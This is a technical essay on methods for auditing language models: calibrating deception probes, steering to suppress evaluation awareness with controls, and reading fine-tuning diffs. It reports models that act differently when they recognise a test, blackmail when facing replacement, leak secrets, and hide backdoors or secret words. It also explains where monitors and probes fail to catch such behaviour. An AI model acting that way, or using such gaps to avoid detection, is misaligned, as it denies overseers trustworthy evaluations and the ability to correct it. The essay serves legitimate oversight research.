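Deception probes avoid some of this ambiguity because they use labels, but their results still depend heavily on the contrast. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variance in their performance to the choice of system prompt, the instructions used to create the honest and deceptive examples. On one dataset, using a probe matched to the type of deception raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. An AUROC below 0.5 means that honest responses tend to score higher than deceptive ones, and changing the threshold cannot correct this.

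A common way to set the threshold, associated with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 work, is to run the probe on ordinary chat responses and choose the score that flags 1% of them. Ordinary chat is useful for this because it is plentiful and mostly honest, but the reported detection rate then depends on which chat responses are used.

Even the meaning of "1%" can be unclear. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the 2025 results that succeeded only after copying an apparent discrepancy between the described method and the released code. The described method averages the scores over each response and sets the threshold on the averages, while the code took the 99th percentile of all the individual token scores. Averages vary less than single tokens. If token scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ within a response of $n$ tokens, the averages have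 standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With a correlation of 0.25 and long responses, this is about half of $\sigma$. Under the normal model, the token threshold then lies 4.7 standard deviations above the mean response and flags about two ordinary responses in a million, rather than one in a hundred. This strict threshold could still give better results if the honest responses in the tests score higher than ordinary chat. The 2025 paper warns that small changes, such as using another layer, can greatly change how many lies the probe catches.

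The number of calibration examples matters too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the team looking for sandbagging models calibrated similar probes on a small set of harmless conversations. A later analysis replaced these with Alpaca, a larger set of ordinary instructions. With only 100 conversations, a 1% threshold would depend almost entirely on the one or two that score highest.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most positives at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for its probe for falsification by AI agents. With a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, the probe detects 56.8% of the trajectories with falsification, but at 1% it detects only 18.9%. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, the same AUROC would give detection rates of about 79% and 71%. Some neutral turns must therefore score about as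 high as the trajectories with falsification, and finding out what those turns have in common might help more than raising the AUROC further.

#### A reference from the same conversation

Another option is to take the reference from the conversation the monitor is judging. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether they contain a statement the model should know is false. To monitor an agent, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in the answer themselves, once as "No." and once as "Yes." If $S$ is the probe's score, the monitor uses

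$$S(\text{conversation}, \text{"No."}) - S(\text{conversation}, \text{"Yes."})$$

Anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally, such as an unusual topic or format, cancels out in the difference. This is the reverse of the CCS correction, which removes what all the "Yes" answers have in common across conversations. The average difference on honest conversations may not be zero, so the monitor still needs a threshold.

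Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the method on two models that deny having the same hidden goal. The denial is true for one model and a lie for the other, so no one can tell from the text alone which model is lying. Their most flexible probe, a small transformer that reads six layers, distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995. With thresholds set on data like its training data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

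The wording of the question also affects the number of false alarms. In one set of long coding tasks, general questions produced too many, so the researchers asked specifically whether the agent had worked towards a hidden side task. A specific question helps only if the developer already knows what kind of misbehaviour to ask about.

### When the reference text contains the behaviour

A threshold set on unusually high-scoring text makes the probe miss a behaviour, as in the first row of the earlier table, and one set on unusually low-scoring text produces false alarms. Negative examples can also cause both kinds of error. If they differ from the positive examples in some irrelevant way, the probe may detect the behaviour where it is absent, as Devbunova's first probe did when it flagged rewritten user messages as tests. If they contain the behaviour, the probe may miss it.

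A few mislabelled negative examples have little effect on the probe's direction. If a random share $p$ of them contain the behaviour, the difference in means is multiplied by $1-p$ but keeps its direction, by the same algebra as for averages that include the target examples. If *all* of them contain the behaviour as strongly as the positive examples do, the behaviour cancels out of the difference. This would happen to an evaluation-awareness probe if the researchers wrote the "deployment" prompts themselves and the model represented every artificial prompt as a likely test.

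Thresholds are much more fragile. Suppose a share $p$ of the supposedly ordinary calibration responses are undetected lies, and the researcher sets the threshold to flag a share $a$ of all the responses. Even if every flagged response is a lie, the probe catches at most

$$\frac{a}{p}$$

of the lies in that text, however good it is. At a 1% threshold, calibration text with 2% lies limits detection to 50%, and 5% lies limit it to 20%. In the earlier example, 2% lies would move the threshold from 2.33 to 3.11 and reduce detection from 75% to 45%. False alarms would fall to 0.09%, so the probe would seem to have improved.

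This is a particular risk when developers calibrate a monitor on recent output from the model it will be used on. That output closely matches the model's normal use, which avoids the shifts described earlier, but any misbehaviour that is already common is treated as normal. Developers can check for this with little effort by reading the highest-scoring calibration responses before setting the threshold, because undetected lies should be concentrated there if the probe works at all.

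## Judging a steering effect: unsteered runs, random vectors and unrelated contrasts

A steering experiment needs a comparison, but unsteered runs alone can't show whether the effect depends on the choice of vector. Suppose a model commits blackmail in 20% of unsteered runs, and in 60% after a researcher steers it towards treating the situation as real. A vector with no connection to tests might have raised the rate just as much, so the increase doesn't establish that the model had behaved well only because it recognised a test.

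### What each comparison run rules out

The table lists the usual comparison runs, from least to most demanding. A researcher can reject the explanation in the second column only if the target vector's effect clearly exceeds what happens in the comparison run.

| Comparison run | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | The model would have behaved this way anyway | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
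| Random vector of equal length | Any disturbance of this size has the effect | Any push along a direction the model uses has the effect |
| Vector from an unrelated contrast pair | Any push along a direction the model uses has the effect | The halves of the target pair differ in something besides the concept |
| Vector from a related contrast pair | One particular confound of that kind | Other confounds |

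A *control vector* is either a random vector or a vector from unrelated pairs. The comments on the grader study include an example of a related contrast, machine against human with no mention of grading.

Random vectors are popular because they take no thought to make, but they are a weak control. To see why, let $g$ be the gradient of the behaviour's log-odds with respect to the activations, so that a small push $v$ changes the log-odds by about $g \cdot v$. If $v$ has length $L$ and a random direction in $d$ dimensions, the typical size of this change is

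$$\frac{L\,\lVert g \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In 5,000 dimensions, the typical change from a random vector is about a seventieth of the largest change a vector of the same length could cause. Differences between real activations lie mostly in the directions where activations vary a lot, so vectors built from text do not point in random directions. Suppose all of that variation is spread evenly over $k$ dimensions that also contain $g$. The typical change is then $L\lVert g \rVert/\sqrt{k}$, which is $\sqrt{d/k}$ times larger than for a random vector. With $k = 50$, a contrast between any two sentences would typically have ten times the effect of a random vector.

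Real activations are less regular than this, and the approximation fails when the steering vector is large. Still, a vector can easily outperform random ones just because it was derived from text.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude

AI developers have used steering to check whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the model's 2025 *system card*, which reports a new model's abilities and safety tests. The model rarely did anything harmful when it said it was in a test. Discarding those runs might have missed cases where the model recognised a test without saying so, so the researchers tried to suppress its internal representations of evaluation and measured its behaviour.

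The vectors in *Tim Hua's Shortform* came from two sources. Some were features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to break activations down into many parts, each ideally with one meaning. Others came from contrast pairs, such as one statement that the following scenario is real and another that it is fiction.

Suppressing these representations could increase misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperating with misuse and going along with leading scenarios. The size of the effect depended on the scenario and the vector. Even with the worst vector, Sonnet 4.5 showed no more misalignment than Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4, and with most vectors it showed less. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness accounts for only some of the improvement over those models. It found no sign that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suspects instead that recognising a test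 brings the model's ethical principles to mind.

The disagreement between vectors is a problem for this conclusion, because "real" can be the opposite of several things. A novel is fictional and a phishing email is fake, but neither is a test. One of the features that Anthropic found growing stronger during training represents fake or suspicious content and promotes words such as "fraud". Suppressing a feature like that could make a model less wary of dubious requests in general. It would then comply with more of them even if its belief about being in a test never changed, and compliance was the main failure that Anthropic observed. Steering with random vectors couldn't detect this. A better check would be to steer with the same vector while the model sorts phishing emails from genuine ones, and see whether it mistakes more of the phishing emails for genuine.

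The unsteered rate also affects how to interpret an increase under steering. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5 gave no misaligned responses in the unsteered tests, where it mentioned the evaluation more than 80% of the time. A rate that starts at zero can only rise, so a generic disturbance that changed it would also increase it.

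#### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the experiment for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. According to the system card, as quoted in *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, suppressing evaluation awareness led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, again mostly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts.

*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a more detailed passage, apparently from the same card. One vector, which contrasted testing with conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention evaluation less often. With this vector, the model showed misaligned behaviour more often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but less often than unsteered Sonnet 4.5. The other evaluation vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects.

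The random controls make this better evidence than a comparison with unsteered runs alone, because they make a generic disturbance a less likely explanation. But they don't show what effect a vector from an unrelated contrast pair would have had. And if all the vectors suppressed evaluation awareness, it is odd that only one of them had much effect.

A model that mentions evaluation less often after steering may still be aware that it is being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a method that translates activations into ordinary text. During the audit of Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. The same steering vector can also affect a model's behaviour and its statements differently. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*,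 steering a specially trained model towards recognising a test made it act more as it does in tests, without a matching increase in how often it mentioned them.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour. Steering is one of the few ways to estimate this, so it increasingly matters whether its results are specific to evaluation awareness.

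### A book on the top or the bottom shelf

Bloom's model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute tested this in *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model* (2026). The team used GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model that had already shown signs of gaming alignment tests. Smith describes the experiments in a machine-written news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*.

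The researchers built vectors from the same pairs of texts Anthropic used, which contrast evaluation with deployment. Like Anthropic, they added each vector at all layers at once. They then measured how often GLM-5 used blackmail in the scenario where an AI assistant faces replacement. To check that steering hadn't severely impaired the model, they monitored its scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions.

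They also built control vectors from pairs unrelated to evaluation or alignment. In one pair, a woman places a book on the bottom shelf in the first sentence and on the top shelf in the second. Steering with this vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as steering with a vector built to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail. When steered towards "top shelf", GLM-5 did not blackmail anyone and often said that it was in an evaluation.

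Other results were also hard to interpret. A vector's effect didn't always grow with its strength, and could reverse at higher strengths. One vector made GLM-5 mention evaluation less often, but also made it less likely to misbehave in the runs where it didn't mention evaluation. If only awareness of the test kept the model from blackmail, suppressing that awareness should have made blackmail more likely.

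The team also tried two vectors meant to change what the model thinks an evaluation is for, such as measuring safety or capability. In preliminary tests, these worked at least as well as the vectors for suppressing awareness altogether. The new vectors need unrelated controls as much as the original ones do.

#### What survives

The team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming, but wants more work before anyone relies on the results, including research into why unrelated vectors have such large effects. This seems right. A large change in blackmail after steering is weak evidence that evaluation awareness influences blackmail, since the book vector, which is about shelves, can cause one too. Evaluation awareness may still influence blackmail despite this result.

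A control vector has to resemble the target vector in everything except the concept, but it can still change behaviour. Smith is therefore wrong to conclude that laboratories should rely less on unrelated vectors as a baseline because they aren't neutral. If patients in a drug trial improve just as much on a placebo, that result is evidence about the drug, and dropping the placebo would only hide it.

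The book result has at least two possible explanations. Blackmail in this scenario may be so finely balanced that almost any push tips it one way or the other. Or the book vector may happen to overlap with GLM-5's representation of evaluation, which would explain why it changed how often the model mentioned evaluation as well as how often it blackmailed. In that case the result would fit Anthropic's account rather well. With $e$ as a unit vector for evaluation and $b$ as the book vector, a researcher could separate the two by steering with

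$$b' = b - (e \cdot b)\,e$$

at each layer. If the effect disappears, the overlap was responsible. If it remains, the scenario is probably just easy to tip, although $e$ may also miss part of what the model represents about evaluation.

The result also limits what steering with both signs can show. An effect that reverses with the sign of the vector is better evidence than one that doesn't, because general damage should look much the same in both directions. But the book vector's effect also reversed cleanly. A reversal shows that the direction of steering matters, but the researcher still has to show that the vector represents the concept it is named after. Predicting the sign in advance helps only a little, since a guess would be right half the time.

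### What random vectors do

Even random vectors can change behaviour substantially. The commenter who analysed the automated-grader vector also tested a random vector of the same length. The table uses figures from *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* to show how much each measure changed between subtracting and adding each vector. Changes are in percentage points, except for the reward-hacking gap, which has its own scale.

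| Test | Grader vector, strength 0.1 | Random vector, strength 0.1 | Grader vector, strength 0.3 | Random vector, strength 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causing a death | +34 | +6 | +70 | −18 |
| Leaking secrets | +16 | −16 | +58 | −46 |
| Reward-hacking gap | +10 | −1 | +27 | −3 |
| TruthfulQA | −4.7 | +1.0 | −8.5 | +0.4 |

The signs of the random vector's effects are arbitrary, because the commenter could just as well have drawn the opposite vector, so only their sizes matter. At a strength of 0.1, the random vector changed the rate of leaking exactly as much as the grader vector did, and at 0.3 its effect on leaking was still four fifths as large. The grader vector's effects on reward hacking, truthfulness and causing a death stand out much more clearly.

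The random vector had its largest effects in the two agentic scenarios. One plausible reason is that these are long runs with a yes-or-no outcome, so a small change in an early sentence can alter the rest of the run. TruthfulQA averages over many separate questions, so small effects should tend to cancel out. If so, agentic scenarios most need controls, even though each control takes the most compute there.

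The study tested only one random vector, though, and a different one might have had a much larger or smaller effect. Another commenter asked for "top shelf" and "bottom shelf" controls, reasoning that if these had effects as large as the grader vector's, the result would be better evidence of the oddness of language models than of anything about graders. The researchers agreed that the study should have included them.

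In 2025, researchers steered several families of open chat models while giving them 100 harmful requests. They found that steering in a random direction, or with an innocuous feature for Portuguese text, could make models comply. The effects of safety training seem easier to disrupt than many of a model's abilities, so an increase in harmful compliance is poor evidence that a vector has anything to do with safety.

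In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger activates, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They steered along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such backdoors. Without the random controls, they would not have seen that this direction worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone checking a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

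### Models whose deployment behaviour is known

Control vectors can show that an effect is specific, but not that the steered model behaves as it would in deployment. Nobody knows how an ordinary model would behave in deployment, so Hua and colleagues trained a model whose deployment behavior they knew.

Hua and colleagues continued the pretraining of Nvidia's Llama Nemotron 49B on documents saying that the model adds type hints (notes on what kind of value each variable holds) to its Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. The documents also described a cue that the model is being evaluated. A second stage of training reinforced the type-hint behavior. When the researchers then added a steering vector during evaluation, the model wrote code as it does in deployment, even with the cue present.

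The vector came from the original model, before the extra training. The model hadn't yet learned the link between evaluations and type hints, so the vector couldn't encode it. The vector more likely worked through the model's general representation of a test. Steering may instead have damaged the model, which might then write simpler code with fewer type hints. Testing unrelated vectors that affect code quality equally would help rule this out.

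The trained habit was also fragile. *Some short prompts can still trick an eval-aware model organism* reports that adding short user prompts worded like system prompts cut the evaluation behaviour to 29%, close to the 26% seen in deployment, even though the cue was still present. Tim Hua replicated the effect, with somewhat different numbers. If a few words can suppress the habit, doing so by steering is less impressive, and a habit that developed throughout a model's training may be harder to suppress.

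*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests steering both towards deployment and towards evaluation. Without steering, its model produces a known marker on 98.2% of questions from StrategyQA, a reasoning benchmark, but on only 4.4% of real users' messages. Steering towards deployment with one of the paper's vectors reduced the marker rate to 76.0% on the benchmark. Steering towards evaluation raised it to 23.6% on users' messages. The increase is harder to explain as damage to the model, because damage would not be expected to make an arbitrary marker more frequent.

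However, steering closed only about a quarter of the gap between the two settings in one direction and a fifth in the other. If a model like this misbehaved whenever it left out the marker, the steered runs would show misbehaviour on 24% of the benchmark questions, while the true rate in deployment would be near 96%. A steered rate can therefore greatly underestimate misbehaviour in deployment, even when the vector does what its name suggests. The same problem could affect Anthropic's finding that Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than earlier models with its evaluation awareness suppressed, since nobody knows how much of that awareness the steering removed.

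### Ranking the target among many controls

With one control vector, a researcher can't tell whether the target's effect is unusual. With many, the researcher can report where the target falls among them. Suppose there are $m$ controls, $T$ is the target's effect, and $T_j$ is the effect of control $j$. If the target is no different in kind from the controls, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $m+1$ vectors. The probability of ranking at least as high as it did is then

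$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : T_j \geq T\}}{m + 1}$$

A target that beats all of 19 controls has $p = 1/20 = 0.05$. If two of the 19 match or beat it, $p$ is 0.15. Beating a single control gives only 0.5, and reaching 0.01 requires at least 99 controls. The method requires no assumption about how the effects are distributed, which helps when a shelf vector can move a rate from one extreme to the other. It also doesn't depend on the unsteered rate, because subtracting the same number from every effect leaves the ranking unchanged. The unsteered run is still needed to measure how large the change is.

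Khan and colleagues used a similar design when they compared their emotion vectors with 50 random directions. Beating all 50 corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.02. Because the controls were random, the result rules out a generic disturbance as the explanation but doesn't show how well an unrelated contrast would have done.

#### Treating the controls like the target

The calculation is valid only if the target gets no advantage that the controls lack. Tuning is the easiest advantage to overlook. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the researchers tried each direction and sign in 33 settings (eleven groups of layers at three strengths) and kept the setting with the largest effect that did not lower accuracy too much. A mediocre vector will often look good in the best of 33 settings, so each control should go through the same search before the ranking.

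Trying several target vectors is also an advantage. If $k$ target vectors are no different from the $m$ controls, the chance that the highest-ranked vector of all is one of the targets is

$$\frac{k}{m+k}$$

With 19 controls and three targets, the false-positive rate is 0.14, not 0.05. The Opus 4.6 result is a case like this, because one of several evaluation vectors stood out. With three targets, it would take 57 controls to bring the rate back to 0.05. Alternatively, the researchers could name one main vector before seeing any results.

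Testing many behaviours creates the same difficulty. With ten independent behaviours, the chance that at least one reaches a p-value of 0.05 by luck is about 40%. One solution is to divide each behaviour's effects by their typical spread across all the vectors, take each vector's largest value over the ten behaviours, and rank the vectors by that value. This gives each control vector the same ten chances to show a large effect.

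Control pairs should be unrelated to the target and varied in topic. A contrast between polite and rude sentences is related to blackmail, and a list of sentences only about shelves would cover very little of what the model represents. It is best to write the list and decide which half of each pair counts as positive before running anything, using the same format as the target pairs and the same number of pairs per vector. Every control then has to stay in, because removing the book vector afterwards on the grounds that it "turned out to matter" would make the target look more special than it is.

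#### How many runs each control needs

Nineteen controls sound expensive, but each needs fewer runs than one might expect. Suppose the true effects of unrelated vectors on blackmail have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 50 runs per vector and a rate near one half, sampling error adds about 7 points, so the observed effects have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{15^2 + 7^2} \approx 17$$

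With 20 runs per vector instead of 50, the same budget covers two and a half times as many controls. The sampling error is then 11 points and the total noise is about 19 points, which is only slightly higher than with 50 runs. For the ranking, the target has to get the same number of runs as each control, but the researcher can run it more often afterwards to measure its effect precisely.

### Matching length and damage

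A longer control vector disturbs the model more, so control vectors should be the same length as the steering vector. When researchers steer at several layers, the lengths have to match at each layer, because activations usually grow longer with depth and a vector that has little effect late in the network can be far too strong early on. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* sets steering strength at 4%, 8% or 12% of the median length of the residual stream at each layer. Using the same percentage for every vector gives them equal lengths at each layer.

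Equal length does not mean equal disturbance, however. By the argument about gradients above, a push along directions that the model uses should change its output more than a random push of the same length. A second comparison can match vectors by how much they disturb the model on ordinary text, using the KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions. For small pushes, the divergence grows with the square of the strength. If a vector at strength $c_0$ produces a divergence of $K_0$, the strength that produces a chosen divergence $K$ is about

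$$c = c_0\sqrt{\frac{K}{K_0}}$$

A control that disturbs ordinary text four times as much as the target at the same length should therefore be applied at half the strength. The evidence for a steering effect is much stronger if the target beats its controls at both equal length and equal disturbance than if it beats them at only one.

Capability tests serve a similar purpose but are cruder. The study with the marker accepted only settings that kept accuracy on 200 StrategyQA questions within 5 points of the unsteered model's. With that many questions, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small losses could easily go unnoticed. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that is obvious in a model's written answers, because picking a letter is much easier than writing a coherent paragraph. Blackmail requires several coherent emails, so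 damage can lower the measured rate of misbehaviour. It can also raise the rate by disrupting the training that made the model refuse.

The range of usable steering strengths may also be narrow. In the tests in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, the gap between a strength that works and one that breaks the model was smaller in larger models. If that holds for the largest current models, researchers will have to test more closely spaced strengths to find a usable one. This gives the target vector more chances than the controls to produce a good result, unless researchers run the same search for the controls.

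Effects in percentage points also depend on the unsteered rate. Raising the log-odds by 1.5 takes a rate of 50% to 82%, but a rate of 1% to only 4%, so the same vector would look much stronger in the first scenario than in the second. This problem affects comparisons of the target's effects across scenarios, but not comparisons between the target and its controls within a scenario.

### When the model can detect the steering

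All of these comparisons assume that the model responds to the content of the vector and not to being steered. But *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven chat models to report when a vector had been injected, and they also detected vectors for concepts left out of the training. The best model detected 95.5% of the injections.

Whether models notice without such training is less clear. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran a year's worth of injection experiments on many open models and got messy results. Much of what looks like introspection in these models has other explanations. The models most likely to have the ability are closed, so outsiders can't test them this way.

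Detection would be a particular problem for steering meant to suppress evaluation awareness. Few people outside a laboratory inject vectors into a model, so a model that detected the injection would have good evidence that it was being tested. The steering would then restore some of the awareness it was meant to suppress, and the model would look safer than it is.

Control vectors offer a partial check. If detection alone drove a model's behaviour, vectors of every kind and both signs should make it mention evaluation more often. In GLM-5, steering with the book vector towards the top shelf led to frequent mentions of evaluation, but steering towards the bottom shelf led to blackmail, so detection is unlikely to be the whole explanation there. It could still weaken every vector's effect somewhat, and ranking the vectors would not reveal a bias they all share.

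## Using another model as the reference

A reference point can also come from a different model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, and the original model's activations can serve as the reference. To see what the training changed, a researcher runs the same text through both models and subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. Most of what the text contributes cancels, so the researcher doesn't need to write matched prompts. But the subtraction treats whatever the original model already did as neutral.

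### The procedure and its assumptions

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, average the difference over many texts, separately for each token position $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h^{\text{new}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{old}}_j(x_i)\right]$$

They then translate $\bar\delta_j$ into words, or add a multiple of it to the new model's activations and see what the model writes.

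The method assumes that both models use the same coordinates. A shift common to all of one model's activations cancels in a difference in means within that model, but not in a difference between two models. If fine-tuning adds a vector $c$ to every activation and the later layers learn to subtract it, the two models behave identically, but the difference between their activations is $c$. Light fine-tuning is unlikely to cause a large shift of this kind because it changes the original weights only a little. Two models trained separately from scratch can't be expected to share coordinates.

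Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, offer some evidence that the assumption holds. They took a tool trained to translate one model's activations into text and back, and applied it to lightly fine-tuned versions of that model. It reconstructed their activations nearly as well as the original's, with a noticeable loss only for the largest of four models. They also measure how far fine-tuning moves an activation, after scaling all activations to the same length:

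$$\text{activation shift} = \frac{\lVert h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h^{\text{old}} - \bar h^{\text{old}} \rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means that fine-tuning did not change the activation. The denominator is the average squared distance from the mean, which is half the average squared distance between two independent activations. A value of 2 therefore means that fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as switching to an unrelated prompt would.

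A large shift doesn't show which assumption has failed, if either has. In *Personality Vector* (2025), the cosine similarity between the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and those of versions fine-tuned for a personality falls steadily with depth. The cosine similarity alone can't show whether the deeper layers represent the new personality or their coordinates have drifted.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

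Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as bad tips for baking cakes. Six had trained on harmful advice, which made their behavior harmful more generally, and six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game. The last had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

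The researchers recorded activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the training. The differences still pointed to the training topic, and for one cake model they translated into words such as "Culinary". When the researchers steered the cat model with its difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

An investigating agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained on. With the activation results and five prompts to send to both models, it identified the broad topic for 91% of the models. The best agent without those results identified it for 39%, even with fifty prompts. Both agents did worse on the details, with the first scoring at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

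Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, even at the start of an unrelated web page. To test this, they replaced the new model's coordinate along the difference with the old model's coordinate at the same token, which amounts to affine editing with the old model's coordinate as the zero. As expected from overfitting, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested and better on ordinary text in two of them. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, replacing coordinates along unrelated directions also did damage. The researchers think its activations had moved too far from the old model's, so the two models no longer seem to share coordinates.

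#### Mixing in ordinary data

Adding ordinary web text to the 40,000 synthetic documents weakened the trace. One ordinary text for every ten documents reduced it significantly, and with equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade rose above 2. Most of the models still learned the false facts fairly well, although Llama 3.2 1B learned them less well. Mixing ordinary chat into the harmful advice also weakened the trace, but the misalignment persisted.

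Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace in the same tests, even though it changes behaviour hugely by turning a text predictor into an assistant. The absence of a trace is therefore very weak evidence that a model's behaviour hasn't changed. The 91% is best read as a result about narrow training.

#### Comparing outputs instead

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compares the two models' outputs instead of their activations. At each position in a sample of web text, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. This found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every tested ratio of ordinary texts to documents, up to two to one. Comparing outputs also makes the coordinate problem much easier, because the vocabulary supplies the coordinates and the models only need to share a tokenizer.

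The method also helped with a harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have 52 odd biases and then to hide them. The top tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate", for example, matched a bias towards putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. The top tokens also depended on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual text produced words for colours, which matched a bias about Spanish answers.

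Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied models that hide a secret word, and in most cases recovered the word from activation differences. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to generate anything.

### Persona drift during training

A researcher who knows which trait to look for can measure the difference along one direction. Anthropic proposes this use for its persona vectors, which come from responses with and without a trait. If $\hat v$ is a trait's vector scaled to length 1, the drift from the original model is

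$$D = \hat v \cdot \left(\bar h^{\text{new}} - \bar h^{\text{old}}\right)$$

Drift can be hard to predict from the data. One of Anthropic's datasets contained only wrong answers to maths problems, but training on it made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more likely to make things up. Anthropic therefore also used the vectors to estimate, before training, how much each sample would increase a trait. In tests on real chatbot conversations, models trained on the samples with the highest estimates showed more of the trait than models trained on random samples, and models trained on the samples with the lowest estimates usually showed less. This held even after another language model had removed the samples that openly displayed the trait.

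One way to validate $D$ is to correlate it with measured traits across many fine-tuned models. If the models all come from the same original, a high correlation would support the vector but wouldn't show that the original was neutral. The subtracted term, $\hat v \cdot \bar h^{\text{old}}$, is the same for every model, and subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation. The correlation would therefore be just as high if the original were already extremely sycophantic.

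The vector also has to keep its meaning through training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors from early in the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model, still steer the finished chat model. This is good evidence that the directions survive, but $D$ also requires the zero point not to move. If fine-tuning shifts all activations for some unrelated reason and the shift has a component along $\hat v$, the result looks like a change of personality. Measuring the drift along many control vectors would show how much to expect even without a change of personality.

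### Three references for one audit

Suppose an auditor is examining a chat model that someone has fine-tuned on medical documents, and could subtract any of three models. One is the pretrained model, before any chat training. Another is the chat model just before the fine-tuning. The third is a copy of that chat model, fine-tuned on harmless documents in the same format. Let $a$ be what chat training added, $f$ what the document format added and $b$ the bad behaviour. If these simply add up,

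$$\begin{aligned}
\text{audited} - \text{pretrained} &= a + f + b\\
\text{audited} - \text{previous chat} &= f + b\\
\text{audited} - \text{harmless copy} &= b
\end{aligned}$$

The table gives made-up strengths for four features. The pretrained model already has 1 unit of flattery, and chat training adds 2 more. The last row gives the share of each column's squared length that comes from bad advice, assuming the features are at right angles to each other.

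| Feature | Audited model | Minus pretrained | Minus previous chat | Minus harmless copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant manner | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Document headings | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Flattery | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad medical advice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share due to bad advice | 6% | 7% | 20% | 100% |

Subtracting the harmless copy's activations isolates the bad advice, but it removes the flattery completely, as does subtracting the previous chat model's. An auditor who used either reference could correctly say that the fine-tuning added no flattery, but couldn't conclude that the model doesn't flatter. Even subtracting the pretrained model's activations removes a third of the flattery.

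The headings are the largest change when the reference is the previous chat model. Kocher and colleagues found a real case of this in a model trained on false facts about cakes and code. When they sorted the boosted tokens into five groups, one group was almost entirely fragments of words in capitals, from the headings of the synthetic documents. Those fragments are easy to recognise as formatting, but other cases would not be. For example, if the training answers are short and leave out the usual disclaimers, the difference could look like a loss of caution.

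#### Testing a harmless copy

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. For each backdoor, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. They compared both the backdoored model and its control with the original, rather than subtracting the control, to see whether the control would be flagged in the same way.

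One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained the word "BadMagic". When Petrowitsch and colleagues compared weights instead of activations, words about refusal ranked near the top. But in the version trained with LoRA, a method that learns a small addition to the weights, those words ranked just as high in the control, which always refused. The comparison had therefore detected training about refusal, regardless of whether the model learned to refuse or to comply.

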